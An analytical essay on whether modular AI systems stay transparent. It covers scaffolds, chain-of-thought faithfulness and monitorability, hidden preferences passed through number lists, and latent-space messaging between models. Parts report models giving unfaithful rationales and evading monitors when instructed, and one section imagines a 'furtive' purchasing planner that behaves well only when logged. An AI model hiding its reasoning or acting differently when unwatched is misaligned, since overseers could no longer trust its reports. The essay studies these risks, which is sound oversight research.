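Drexler's 2019 report on Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) led many readers to expect that the ability would be widely spread. In his 2023 reassessment, *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, Barnett says the report gave him the impression, which Drexler may not have intended, that companies would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy. They would begin with the cheapest, and automation would spread gradually. On this reading, "general intelligence" would be a name for the whole collection of services. The reading may be too narrow, since a summary on Lifeboat's site mentions services "both narrow and broad".

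Barnett thinks the report missed the importance of *foundation models*, large models that developers train once on very varied data and then adapt cheaply to particular tasks. In his made-up example, automating each task separately costs $1 trillion, so ten tasks cost $10 trillion. If a general model costs $999 billion and each adaptation costs $1 billion, ten tasks cost $1.009 trillion, and an eleventh adds only $1 billion. Few companies can afford to train the general model, so most services will be built on a handful of models, and a fault in one may appear in every service built on it.

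Barnett still expects some specialisation, because a large general model is expensive to run and a smaller one may be good enough for translation. In the discussion of *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, he granted that Drexler had probably exaggerated how transparent a system of services would be. Another participant said that the field could have become modular but had instead produced "three big labs with three big foundation models". Barnett replied that GPT-4 was not very modular but that people might use it in a modular way, just as companies divide work among human assistants who each have general abilities.

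Drexler's later open agencies allow for this. But narrow components, such as the model that finds delivery dates, are easier to test thoroughly. A system loses that advantage when a general model fills every role.

### One model in two harnesses

Recent results on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark help separate a model's contribution from its scaffold's. The benchmark consists of small puzzle games that a system has to work out by playing. ARC Prize, the foundation behind it, runs models in two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, a model in the Standard harness carries forward the notes it has chosen to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning state between requests and condenses long conversations.

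ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter. The Provider Adapter result also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its score in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

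OpenAI had reported a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of turning on the settings that retain the model's reasoning and condense its conversations. In one game, where no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, Sol completed all six levels in OpenAI's harness.

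So a scaffold can make a very large difference to a model whose weights stay the same. But the adapter adds no planner, critic or puzzle specialist. It lets one general model continue its earlier work instead of starting again from its notes, and all the ability to understand a new game is still in that model. Changing the model also makes a large difference. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8%, 55 points below Astra.

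This change is awkward for people who want readable interfaces. Notes are the kind of memory that Drexler recommends, as do Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, while ARC Prize describes the reasoning state in the better-scoring harness as "opaque". OpenAI may be able to read more of that state than an outside user can, and the adapter also condenses conversations, so the 37-point gap doesn't measure the effect of readability alone. Still, a developer who insisted on the notes would have paid more for a worse result here, which is the kind of "tax" that Carlsmith expects.

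More elaborate scaffolds aren't always better. One prize-winning entry in the ARC-AGI-3 competition had its best run with all of the scaffold's extra components switched off (ARC Prize, 2026).

### More agents on the same budget

The harness results concern one model working alone. Several agents might still achieve something that one can't, and multi-agent systems often do well in published tests. They also tend to use more computation, because each agent reads and writes its own text. A fair comparison must give both sides the same tools and measure the computation each uses. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) makes such a comparison, recording each system's accuracy and the number of tokens (fragments of text) it uses.

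*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares single agents with multi-agent systems that have the same reasoning budget, on questions that require several linked steps. The test used models from three families (Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5), and single agents consistently matched or outperformed the multi-agent systems.

The paper offers an explanation from information theory. Let *A* be the right answer, *C* everything the first agent has read, and *M* the message it writes for the next one. If the message depends only on what the first agent has read, then

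*I*(*A*; *M*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *C*)

where *I*(*A*; *M*) is the amount of information that the message contains about the answer. This rule, the Data Processing Inequality, means that a message can lose relevant information but can't add any. If the planner told the critic only that Northgate had a good delivery record, no amount of intelligence would enable the critic to discover that Halden was £280 cheaper.

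The inequality doesn't prove that one agent is always better. An agent can have all the relevant information and fail to use it, and a second agent may notice something the first overlooked. Agents can also work in parallel, or look up facts that weren't in the message. The experiment covers one kind of reasoning under one kind of limit. Cemri and colleagues improved ChatDev by changing its prompts and workflow while keeping the same underlying model, so the arrangement clearly matters once a system has several agents.

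The inequality also points to a tradeoff in modular design, because short, simple messages are easier for people to read but leave out more of what the next module might need. Developers can compensate by giving every module the full instruction and all the offers, as the purchasing company does with its critic. The critic can then catch more mistakes, but it can also do the whole job by itself, so separating it from the planner no longer does much to show which of them could have made the decision.

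The company could find out how much dividing the work helps its own system by giving the planner the whole task alone, with the same tools and budget. If the purchases were equally good, the company might still keep the critic for the mistakes it catches and the records it leaves. But the manager would know that almost all of the ability to choose a supplier is in one model whose inner workings nobody can read.

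## Whether the messages between components show what drives them

Suppose the purchasing company changes its scaffold so that the critic no longer sees the suppliers' offers. The critic can now base its decision only on its instructions, its training and the planner's message, "Northgate first, good delivery record", which it approves. To test whether the delivery record made a difference, the manager can delete "good delivery record", run the critic again several times and see whether it still approves.

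The same message is much weaker evidence of what drove the planner. The planner received the instruction, three offers and the notes in memory, and any of these could have led it to put Northgate first. Editing the message afterwards won't show which of them did. Being able to read every message gives people direct evidence only of what the messages cause, not of why a module sent them.

A single module's decisions can also contradict its own reasoning. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had language models play simulated poker, with a reference action for every decision. Wang checked whether each stated decision followed from the model's reasoning, and separately whether the model then did what it had stated. In about a third of the errors that Wang could interpret in Claude Haiku's play, the model estimated its inputs correctly and restated its rule, but then drew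 a conclusion that contradicted the rule. When it misapplied its rule, it erred on the cautious side 99.5% of the time, a bias that a reader could not have learned from the rule alone. An instruction to apply the rule mechanically cut such misapplications from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions.

### Answering subquestions in separate contexts

Dividing a task might itself make a model's written reasoning more faithful. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested this directly. They compared three ways of answering a question such as whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore:

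- In a *chain of thought*, the model writes out its reasoning step by step and then answers.
- In chain-of-thought decomposition, the model writes subquestions ("When was the band Paramore formed?") and answers them one after another, with the original question in view throughout.
- In factored decomposition, the model writes the subquestions, but the scaffold sends each one to a fresh call of the model that sees nothing else. The model then receives the collected answers and uses them to answer the original question.

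The experiments used a model with the same base as Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, and 300 questions from each of four collections. The researchers could not observe the model's true reasoning, so they measured faithfulness indirectly. They cut the written reasoning short to see how much of it the model needed to reach the same answer. They inserted a mistake into one step, let the model continue, and counted how often the final answer changed. They also had the user suggest a wrong answer. They never saw the model mention this suggestion in its reasoning, so any loss of accuracy was a sign that the suggestion had influenced the answer without appearing in the reasoning. In the last test, the right answer to every worked example in the prompt was "A".

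| Measure | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Reliance on the whole text (score from cutting it short) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |
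| Accuracy lost when every example's answer was "A" | 1.2 points | 2.8 points | None (a gain of 2.1) |

Factored decomposition scored best on every measure of faithfulness, though the differences in the last row are small and the researchers attribute its gain there to noise. But it gave the fewest correct answers of the three methods. The same model got 79.7% right when it saw worked examples but wrote no reasoning, so factored decomposition kept about a third of the accuracy that a chain of thought adds.

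In the middle column, the text had more effect on the model's answer than a chain of thought did, but it was a worse record of what had influenced that answer. When the model wrote subquestions with everything in view, a mistake in the text changed its answer three times as often as in a chain of thought, but a wrong suggestion from the user also harmed its answers more.

Factored decomposition reduced the damage because the call that looks up when Paramore formed never sees the user's suggestion and so can't follow it. An engineer can confirm this from the scaffold without understanding the model. But the calls that write the subquestions and combine the answers work from the original question, which includes the suggestion, and the separation doesn't reveal its influence on them. Accuracy still fell by 9.2 points. Occasionally the subanswers supported more than one choice, and the model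 picked one without discussing the conflict.

The purchasing company could use a fresh model call to count how many of Northgate's last ten deliveries were late, and the order of the offers on the list couldn't affect the count. But some call must still weigh punctuality against £280, and that call must have both in its input.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one model on four tasks, and that better ways of examining a model's internal computation could change their conclusions. A later paper, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), reports that unfaithful reasoning also occurs on standard benchmarks, with no suggestions planted in the questions. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely so.

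Separate calls also lose their advantage if each call is given the previous call's conclusions. *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (2026) describes a chain of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents choosing between candidates. After the researchers added one seemingly neutral sentence to the material, the first agent strongly favoured the youngest candidate and cited the sentence as its reason. Later agents treated this reasoning as confirmation, and the bias grew along the chain. Every message was in plain English, and a reader could have followed how the bias spread, but the agreement among four agents would have looked like stronger evidence than it was.

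A stricter approach is to compute the answer directly from the message. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which the model translates a question into a short program, and ordinary software runs the program to get the answer. The program determines the answer, but it doesn't show why the model wrote that program and not another. Young also notes that the method doesn't extend to open-ended questions that can't be translated into code.

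### What reasoning models leave out

Since 2024, developers have trained *reasoning models* to write long chains of thought before they answer or act. If this reasoning were faithful, the company could learn why the planner chose Northgate by reading its chain of thought.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested whether a model's reasoning reveals what influences its answers by planting hints in multiple-choice questions. When a model switched to the hinted answer, presumably because of the hint, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so length alone does not indicate faithfulness. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they used the hints more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

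Young repeated the test with 12 models whose weights are public, on 498 questions. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. These figures are rough, because three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. But the range across models is much wider, so the low figures for the two earlier models don't hold for reasoning models in general.

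A cruder keyword count is more relevant to modular systems. Models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their private reasoning but in only about 28.6% of their final answers. Young suspects that the models suppress the acknowledgement, but a simpler possibility is that answers are short and leave most things out. In either case, a scaffold that passes on and logs only the planner's answer would discard the planner's reasoning, which is the more informative text.

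In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere argue that written reasoning can be useful even if it is incomplete. They want automated monitors to read it and flag signs of misbehaviour. Models that cheat on a task have often written something like "Let's hack" first.

Their main argument concerns the transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier models, which passes data through a fixed number of layers for each token. Results from later layers can get back to earlier ones only through the tokens that the model writes, so any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to go through the text. For hard enough tasks, then, the model must think out loud. On easier tasks it may only tend to, which is a weaker basis for monitoring. Even when the model must write out its steps, people may not be able to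 understand the text, and it may leave out something relevant. By default people usually can understand it, because the model learned to write from human language.

If this argument is right, monitors should catch elaborate schemes more reliably than simple biases. A planner would probably have to work out a strategy in writing to steer a year's orders towards Northgate without attracting attention, but it could favour Northgate in one ranking without writing anything about the preference.

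Korbak and colleagues call the opportunity to monitor a model by reading its reasoning fragile. If developers reward only correct results, the reasoning may drift away from readable English as training continues. If they reward the reasoning for looking sensible, it may become a less accurate record of how the model decides. Training the final answer to please people may also change the reasoning, since the same weights produce both.

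Training puts more pressure on messages between modules than on private reasoning. Developers often leave private reasoning unrewarded, so it can contain things that training discourages in outputs. A planner's message to the critic is an output, and if the planner is rewarded for the critic's approval, training directly shapes the words it uses to get that approval.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

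*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, by Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), proposes two simple measures for tracking how well a model's written reasoning can be monitored. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. Several frontier models scored high on both in October 2025. The measures describe a model's default behaviour and don't test a model that is trying to evade monitoring.

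In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the monitorability tests. Each test gives Astra a task and then asks another model, the monitor, about Astra's behaviour, such as whether a planted hint changed its answer, which steps it took to solve a problem, or whether it cheated in its code. The monitor sees only Astra's chain of thought, only its actions and final outputs, or all three. The score depends on both how many real cases the monitor catches and how many innocent ones it clears.

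Monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse with Astra than with Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Most of the decline came from Astra writing less reasoning, sometimes almost none. In several tests the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length, which fits the view that the model now needs to write less down. The gap did not close in two tests, one of which used health questions that came with a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but in its reasoning Astra gave an "independent-looking rationale" for them. The planner's "good delivery record" could be the same kind of rationale.

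Monitors that saw only actions and final outputs did better with Astra than with Sol. Part of this was a real improvement, since Astra's final answers in the same health test acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did. That is good news for anyone who can read only a component's outputs. But monitors with access to the reasoning still did much better overall than those without it.

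OpenAI also measured how well the models could follow instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as instructions to avoid certain words. When the chain of thought was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. A lower rate is better, because a model that can't adjust its reasoning on request is less likely to be able to disguise it. Astra sometimes evaded monitoring when OpenAI instructed it to. Models can in principle hide information in ordinary-looking text, but OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra conceals its reasoning this way.

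OpenAI adds that most of the worrying results came from tests in which it told the model to evade its monitors. It also says that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. A model can therefore become harder to read even as its behavior improves. OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

Changes in architecture could weaken the argument from necessity further. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) covers the reaction to reports that Astra is a looped transformer, which runs data through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before it writes a token. Several safety experts told Fortune they were less concerned about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read any of a model's reasoning steps.

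### Preferences carried by lists of numbers

Text can also carry traces of a model's preferences that no reader would notice. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. Feng, Springer and colleagues describe the set-up in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026). Researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love owls and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything but numbers in the right format. Then they fine-tune a second copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student never sees the instruction about owls, but it often names the owl as its favourite animal.

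Cloud and colleagues explained this by the two models having started from the same weights. In that case, under suitable conditions, any training that makes the student imitate the teacher's numbers also makes it more like the teacher in other respects. They found no transfer between models that started from different weights.

Researchers have since disputed how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small add-on and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. In its experiments, the effect peaked at intermediate add-on sizes and vanished when all the weights were trained. Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison with the best learning rate for each size. A student with the smallest add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with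 all its weights trained. But more data and other standard ways of restraining a model's training also strengthened the effect, so LoRA can't be the only cause. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports the effect in a small model, Pythia-160M, with all its weights trained.

Tang and colleagues also measured how much a shared origin matters. They compared each student's preference for the target animal with that of control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students exceeded every control, and the median rise among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had been trained on their data in a different order, 19% of students exceeded every control, with a median rise of 0.8 points. Transfer also occurred between different families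 of model, so a shared origin is not necessary, but in Pythia it makes the effect far stronger.

The signal can be as simple as how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues wrote artificial lists that copied only the teacher's number frequencies, with the numbers in random order. These lists preserved between 40% and 92% of the transfer in the Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in the OLMo family. A person could count the numbers and still find nothing in the counts to suggest an elephant.

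Abilities can pass between models in the same way as harmless preferences for animals. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen model that had learned to count letters more accurately wrote answers to ordinary instructions. Another copy of the model, trained on those answers, also became better at counting letters, while a control copy's accuracy stayed at 26.6%.

All these students learned by training on the teacher's text. Merely reading the planner's messages doesn't change a critic's weights, and these experiments don't show that the critic would pick up the planner's preferences that way. The risk arises when a company trains on its logs. Suppose the purchasing company fine-tunes next year's critic on this year's planner messages, after removing every mention of Northgate. If both modules come from the same base model, the critic might still acquire the planner's preference, and nobody could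 find the cause by reading the messages. Drexler allows for the cheap arrangement of using one base model in every role, and the effect is strongest under that condition.

Testing the new critic might not reveal whether it is biased. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) that called the student ChatGPT. With a medium-sized add-on and the same prompt in the test, 97.9% of the student's replies mentioned wolves, against 8.9% before training. With Qwen's usual prompt, 0.9% did. This sensitivity to the prompt could protect a system whose modules have different prompts, but it could also lead a tester who used the wrong prompt to declare the critic unbiased.

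### How much a message can hold

The number of different messages that an interface allows sets a limit on how much information can pass through it. If a model chooses each of *n* tokens from a vocabulary of *V*, it can write *V*<sup>n</sup> different messages. The limit in bits, where one bit distinguishes two possibilities, is the logarithm of that number. For a message of 400 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, it is:

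log<sub>2</sub>(50,000<sup>400</sup>) = 400 × log<sub>2</sub>(50,000) ≈ 400 × 15.6 ≈ 6,200 bits

An approve-or-reject verdict carries at most one bit. Real messages contain much less usable information than the 6,200-bit limit, because most sequences of tokens are gibberish, but they still have room for content that a reader overlooks. Even one of the teacher's lists, with ten numbers from 0 to 999, can hold about 100 bits, and 10,000 such lists can hold about a million.

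A narrow interface makes the receiving module much easier to test. If the payment step receives only "approve" or "reject" from the critic, an engineer can try both. Nobody could try every 400-token message, since the number of possibilities has about 1,880 digits. FIDES also relies on a narrow interface when it lets the planner learn only "yes" or "no" about an untrusted email.

But a narrow interface doesn't make the sender honest. Choosing among Northgate, Halden and a third supplier takes less than two bits, so a planner with a hidden preference could act on that preference through even the narrowest useful interface. Together, a thousand one-bit verdicts can also carry a thousand bits. And a one-bit verdict gives the manager no explanation. If she asks the critic for 400 tokens of reasons, she can check them against the offers, but the critic also gets more ways to influence whatever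 reads them next.

### Exchanging internal states in place of text

Several research groups want to pass even more information between models by removing the text. As a language model reads, each of its layers stores numbers about every token in a *KV cache*, which the model uses to process later tokens. A second model normally has to wait for the first to write a message, then read it to build its own cache. Receiving the first model's cache directly would let it skip both steps.

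Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, built such a system, called LatentMAS, with four roles: planner, critic, refiner and solver. The planner feeds its internal state back into itself as the next input, without turning it into a word, for up to 80 steps. The scaffold then attaches the planner's whole cache to the critic's. The critic and refiner work the same way, and only the solver writes text. The system requires no extra training.

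On nine benchmarks in mathematics, science, common sense and programming, LatentMAS was up to 14.6% more accurate than the systems it was compared with. It ran about four times as fast as agents that exchanged text and produced at least 70% fewer tokens. The tests used fairly small models, with 3 to 14 billion weights, and its accuracy advantage was sometimes tiny or absent. On one set of easy science questions, the 8-billion-weight model scored 98.8% with LatentMAS and 99.1% with text.

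Zou and colleagues also estimate how much text it would take to express the same internal states. Let *d* be how many numbers make up one state, *m* the number of steps and |*V*| the size of the vocabulary. On an assumption about how models represent concepts, the number of tokens must grow at least in proportion to

*d* × *m* / log |*V*|

For their largest model, they conclude that internal steps can be 471 times as efficient as text. This figure describes capacity, and the modest gains in accuracy suggest that these tasks used little of it. The capacity is certainly large, even in the smallest Qwen3 model, where a state has 1,024 numbers. At 16 bits each, a single state could hold up to 16,384 bits, more than twice the limit for the whole 400-token message.

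Others have extended the idea to pairs of different models, which need a way to translate one model's cache for the other. In early experiments in *Latent Cache Flow*, Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) trained a small translator that made communication 8.5 times as fast as text and improved the accuracy of the answers. The method in *Think Before You Speak* (2026) needs no trained translator and cuts the wait for the receiving model's first token by a factor of up to 12.2. Copies of one model need no translation (*See What I See, Know What I Think*, 2026), so a system with one base model in every role is also the easiest to convert from text to caches.

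After such a conversion, the company's log would still contain the manager's instruction and the final order, but the plan, the ranking and the critic's objections would be arrays of numbers. The scaffold could record all of these arrays, but people would find them as hard to interpret as the inside of a model, so boundary transparency would no longer give them anything to read. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) warns that this kind of exchange could in theory bypass safety mechanisms that work on language.

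Researchers can still test what effect an unreadable message has. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) proposes replacing the message about one question with a message of similar length about another, while keeping everything else the same. If the receiving agent's answers don't get worse, the message's specific content wasn't helping, even if the system scores well overall. Radhakrishnan and colleagues ran a similar test when they inserted mistakes into written reasoning. Swapping messages can show that the critic depends on what the planner sent, but it doesn't give the manager a readable statement to dispute.

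Communication through internal states is still mostly confined to research. According to *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026), the multi-agent systems people use communicate only in natural language. A survey, *Beyond tokens* (2026), considers text valuable for auditing and safety review but finds that researchers have settled on a compromise, using natural language for final answers and justifications and internal states for the exchanges in between. Those exchanges include the proposals and criticisms that an open agency is supposed to keep visible.

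Drexler expected plans to be readable because the components that carry them out have to interpret them. LatentMAS also weakens this argument, because its critic and solver use the planner's output even though it is never put into words. The argument still holds where a plan reaches a person or ordinary software, such as the payment tool.

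## What records at the boundaries can establish about a system's goals

The purchasing company can keep its messages readable by requiring its modules to communicate in text. In the best version of that arrangement, the scaffold records every message in full, nobody can alter the log, and the people who read it are honest and have plenty of time.

These readers can settle many disputes. If the finance director asks who ordered 40 chairs, they can point to the manager's instruction, which the log records word for word. If Halden complains that nobody considered its offer, the readers can find the offer, at £224 a chair, in the text that the planner received. They can see which module first proposed Northgate, whether the critic objected, and how many model calls the order used. They can also show that a module wasn't at fault. For example, if Halden cut its price an hour after the search,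 the planner can't have ignored the lower price.

All of this is about what happened in one run. The manager may also want to know whether the planner looks for the best purchase or for a reason to buy from Northgate. The answer depends partly on how the planner would choose in situations that no log contains, so the readers have to infer it.

### A thousand purchases and three planners

Suppose the company gives the planner a stricter instruction, to buy the cheapest offer that meets the written conditions. After 1,000 purchases of office supplies, an auditor reads the log. In 970 cases Northgate was cheapest, and the planner bought from Northgate. In the other 30 another supplier was cheapest, and the planner bought from that supplier. The auditor considers three kinds of planner that the company might have:

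- A *frugal* planner always buys the cheapest acceptable offer.
- A *loyal* planner buys from Northgate in nine cases out of ten even when Northgate isn't the cheapest.
- A *furtive* planner buys the cheapest offer when the company keeps a log, and favours Northgate only when it doesn't.

Before reading the log, the auditor thinks the planner is probably frugal. All three planners would have made every one of the 970 purchases from Northgate, so only the other 30 can change her mind. A loyal planner would pass over Northgate one time in ten, so the chance that it would do so all 30 times is 0.1<sup>30</sup>.

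| Planner | Probability before | Chance of making those 30 choices | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frugal | 95% | 1 | 98.96% |
| Loyal | 4% | 10<sup>−30</sup> | Practically zero |
| Furtive | 1% | 1 | 1.04% |

The figures in the last column come from Bayes' rule. The auditor multiplies each starting probability by the chance in the next column, then divides by the sum of the three products. For the furtive planner:

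0.01 / (0.95 + 0.04 × 10<sup>−30</sup> + 0.01) ≈ 0.01 / 0.96 ≈ 1.04%

The log rules out the loyal planner and makes the furtive one very slightly more likely, because some of the loyal planner's probability shifts to it. A million more logged purchases wouldn't help the auditor tell the frugal planner from the furtive one, because both would make the same choice every time. The 1% figure reflects what she believed before she opened the log, and the log hardly changes it.

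A weaker loyalty would also be harder to rule out. If the loyal planner chose Northgate in only one out of ten cases where it was more expensive, it would have about a 4% chance of making all 30 choices. The probability that the planner has this loyalty would then fall from 4% to about 0.2%.

The auditor could also estimate how often the planner fails, without listing possible goals. If it fails on each run with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in 1,000 independent runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>1000</sup>, which equals 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. She can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. But the planner had only 30 opportunities to favour Northgate over a cheaper supplier, and for those the same calculation gives a limit of about 9.5%. Both limits apply only to purchases like the ones in the log, so they don't cover the planner's first order for £50,000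 worth of computers.

The log is more useful against the furtive planner in another way, because it shows the auditor the planner's whole input. The planner can respond to the absence of a log only if something in that input indicates that no log is being kept. If the scaffold sends the same text whether or not it keeps a log, the planner can only guess from the circumstances, such as an order arriving during a network failure. The auditor therefore has to worry about a planner that favours Northgate when its input suggests that nobody is watching, and she can test for this by creating such inputs.

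### Many goals for one pattern of choices

Even if the auditor knew what the planner would do in every possible situation, she still couldn't deduce its goal from that alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove this about observers who try to work out what a person wants. They assume that the observer already knows the person's whole *policy*, written π, which gives the person's action in every situation. The observer wants to split π into a reward *R*, which scores each action in each situation, and a planning method *p*, which turns a reward into a policy:

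*p*(*R*) = π

The planning method includes all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. But any reward will satisfy this equation if the observer chooses a suitable planning method. For a purchasing agent that always buys the cheapest acceptable offer, at least four accounts fit equally well.

| What the agent wants | How it plans |
|---|---|
| Low prices | It picks the option that best serves its goal |
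| High prices | It picks the option that worst serves its goal |
| Nothing, since every outcome scores zero | It buys the cheapest offer whatever its goal is |
| To do whatever it in fact does | It picks the action with the highest immediate score |

Armstrong and Mindermann find that it doesn't help to prefer the simplest explanation that fits, which is how scientists usually deal with this kind of problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Turning the first account in the table into the second takes only two minus signs, one on the reward and one on the planning method, so the two accounts are about equally simple.

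The last two accounts may be simpler still. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reconstruct π, so it can't be much simpler than π. The account with no goal contains π and almost nothing else. A sensible account of a person, with real wishes and specific biases, contains more than that, so it is less simple.

This part of the argument isn't a full proof, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible account is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann call these results semi-formal and claim them only for "reasonable" languages, a term nobody has defined precisely.

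They conclude that the observer needs extra assumptions about the person's wishes or way of planning, which the observer can't get from the behaviour alone. People regularly make such assumptions about one another and often agree on them. The purchasing company can make one too. Developers train language models to succeed at tasks, so a planner that wants high prices and gets every decision exactly wrong is very unlikely. This is a good reason to dismiss the second account, but it comes from knowledge of the training, not from the log.

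For most purposes the company needn't care, because the four agents would make the same purchases. The difference matters when somebody changes an agent's goal or its planning but not both. Improving the planning of an agent whose goal was low prices would get the company better bargains, but correcting the planning of the agent whose goal was high prices would make it start to overpay. Someone who infers a goal to build it into a different system takes the same risk.

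The agent's messages don't remove the ambiguity. The planner's statement that it chose Northgate for the low price is itself an action, and it is consistent with all four accounts.

### The machine that looks up its answers

The philosopher Block reached a related conclusion about intelligence in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a machine that can converse by text for an hour. Only a finite number of conversations fit into an hour of typing, so a large team of programmers could in principle list all those in which one side's replies make sense. When somebody types a sentence, the machine randomly picks a listed conversation that begins with that sentence and types the next line. It does the same after each new sentence.

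The machine would reply sensibly to anything, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", since the programmers thought of every reply. He concludes that two systems could have the same actual and possible behaviour, yet only one would be intelligent because of how it produced that behaviour.

*Behaviorism and psychologism: Why Block's argument against behaviorism is unsound* argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. If that is right, the example doesn't show that behaviour leaves the question open. The machine is also far too large to build, but a small version is easy to imagine. A table listing the right supplier for each of the company's 1,000 orders would match the log perfectly but have no entry for order 1,001.

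Block also reviews an older argument, closer to the question of goals, that what a desire leads someone to do depends on what else he believes and wants. A man who wants an ice cream will take one from you only if he realises that it is an ice cream and doesn't care more about avoiding a debt to you. Similarly, a planner that prefers Northgate and believes the company is watching may buy exactly what a frugal planner would. The auditor has to assume something about the planner's beliefs to infer its preferences from its purchases, and vice versa.

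### Changing the instruction and running it again

An auditor who can run the system can learn much more than one who only reads records of past runs. Many of the 970 uninformative purchases would become useful if she replayed them with a cheaper rival to Northgate. She could also make two offers identical except for the supplier's name, shuffle their order, and run the planner 100 times. If the planner chose Northgate in 80 of those runs, it would have a preference that the instruction didn't account for.

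The auditor can also test the written goal by editing it. If she changes "cheapest" to "fastest delivery" in the instruction and the planner's choices change to match, the written goal controls those choices in the situations she tries, though the planner may have other goals too.

She can also swap a component. Suppose the agent has begun to overpay Northgate, and she replays 100 orders with the old planner and a new one, each with the old memory file and with an empty one. She might count these overpayments:

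| | Old memory | Empty memory |
|---|---|---|
| Old planner | 40 | 12 |
| New planner | 35 | 3 |

Most of the overpayments depend on something in the memory. With an empty memory, the new planner overpays a quarter as often as the old one. With the old memory, the improvement is small, and if she had tried only that combination, she might have concluded that the planner made little difference.

### Whether agents keep to the goal they receive

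Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested how closely an agent keeps to a written goal. They put language models in charge of an imaginary investment fund and gave each a goal in its standing instructions, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received news of more profitable competitors and emails from dissatisfied stakeholders, none of which told it to change its goal. In other runs, the goal was profit and the pressure was environmental.

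They defined *goal drift* as any departure from the original goal and measured it by what the agent bought. If an agent put 80% of its available money into suitable shares without pressure and 60% with pressure, its drift score was 0.2 out of a maximum of 1. This method doesn't depend on the agent's own account of its goal, which might be unfaithful.

When the instructions simply stated the goal, the four models' drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for low emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models, both scored above 0.9 on the profit goal, so an observer who read only their instructions would have been almost completely wrong about what they would buy. Drift fell sharply when the instructions added that the stated goal was the agent's "one and only goal". The models may have preferred low emissions themselves, but Arike and colleagues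 note that the wording of the pressure messages might explain the difference.

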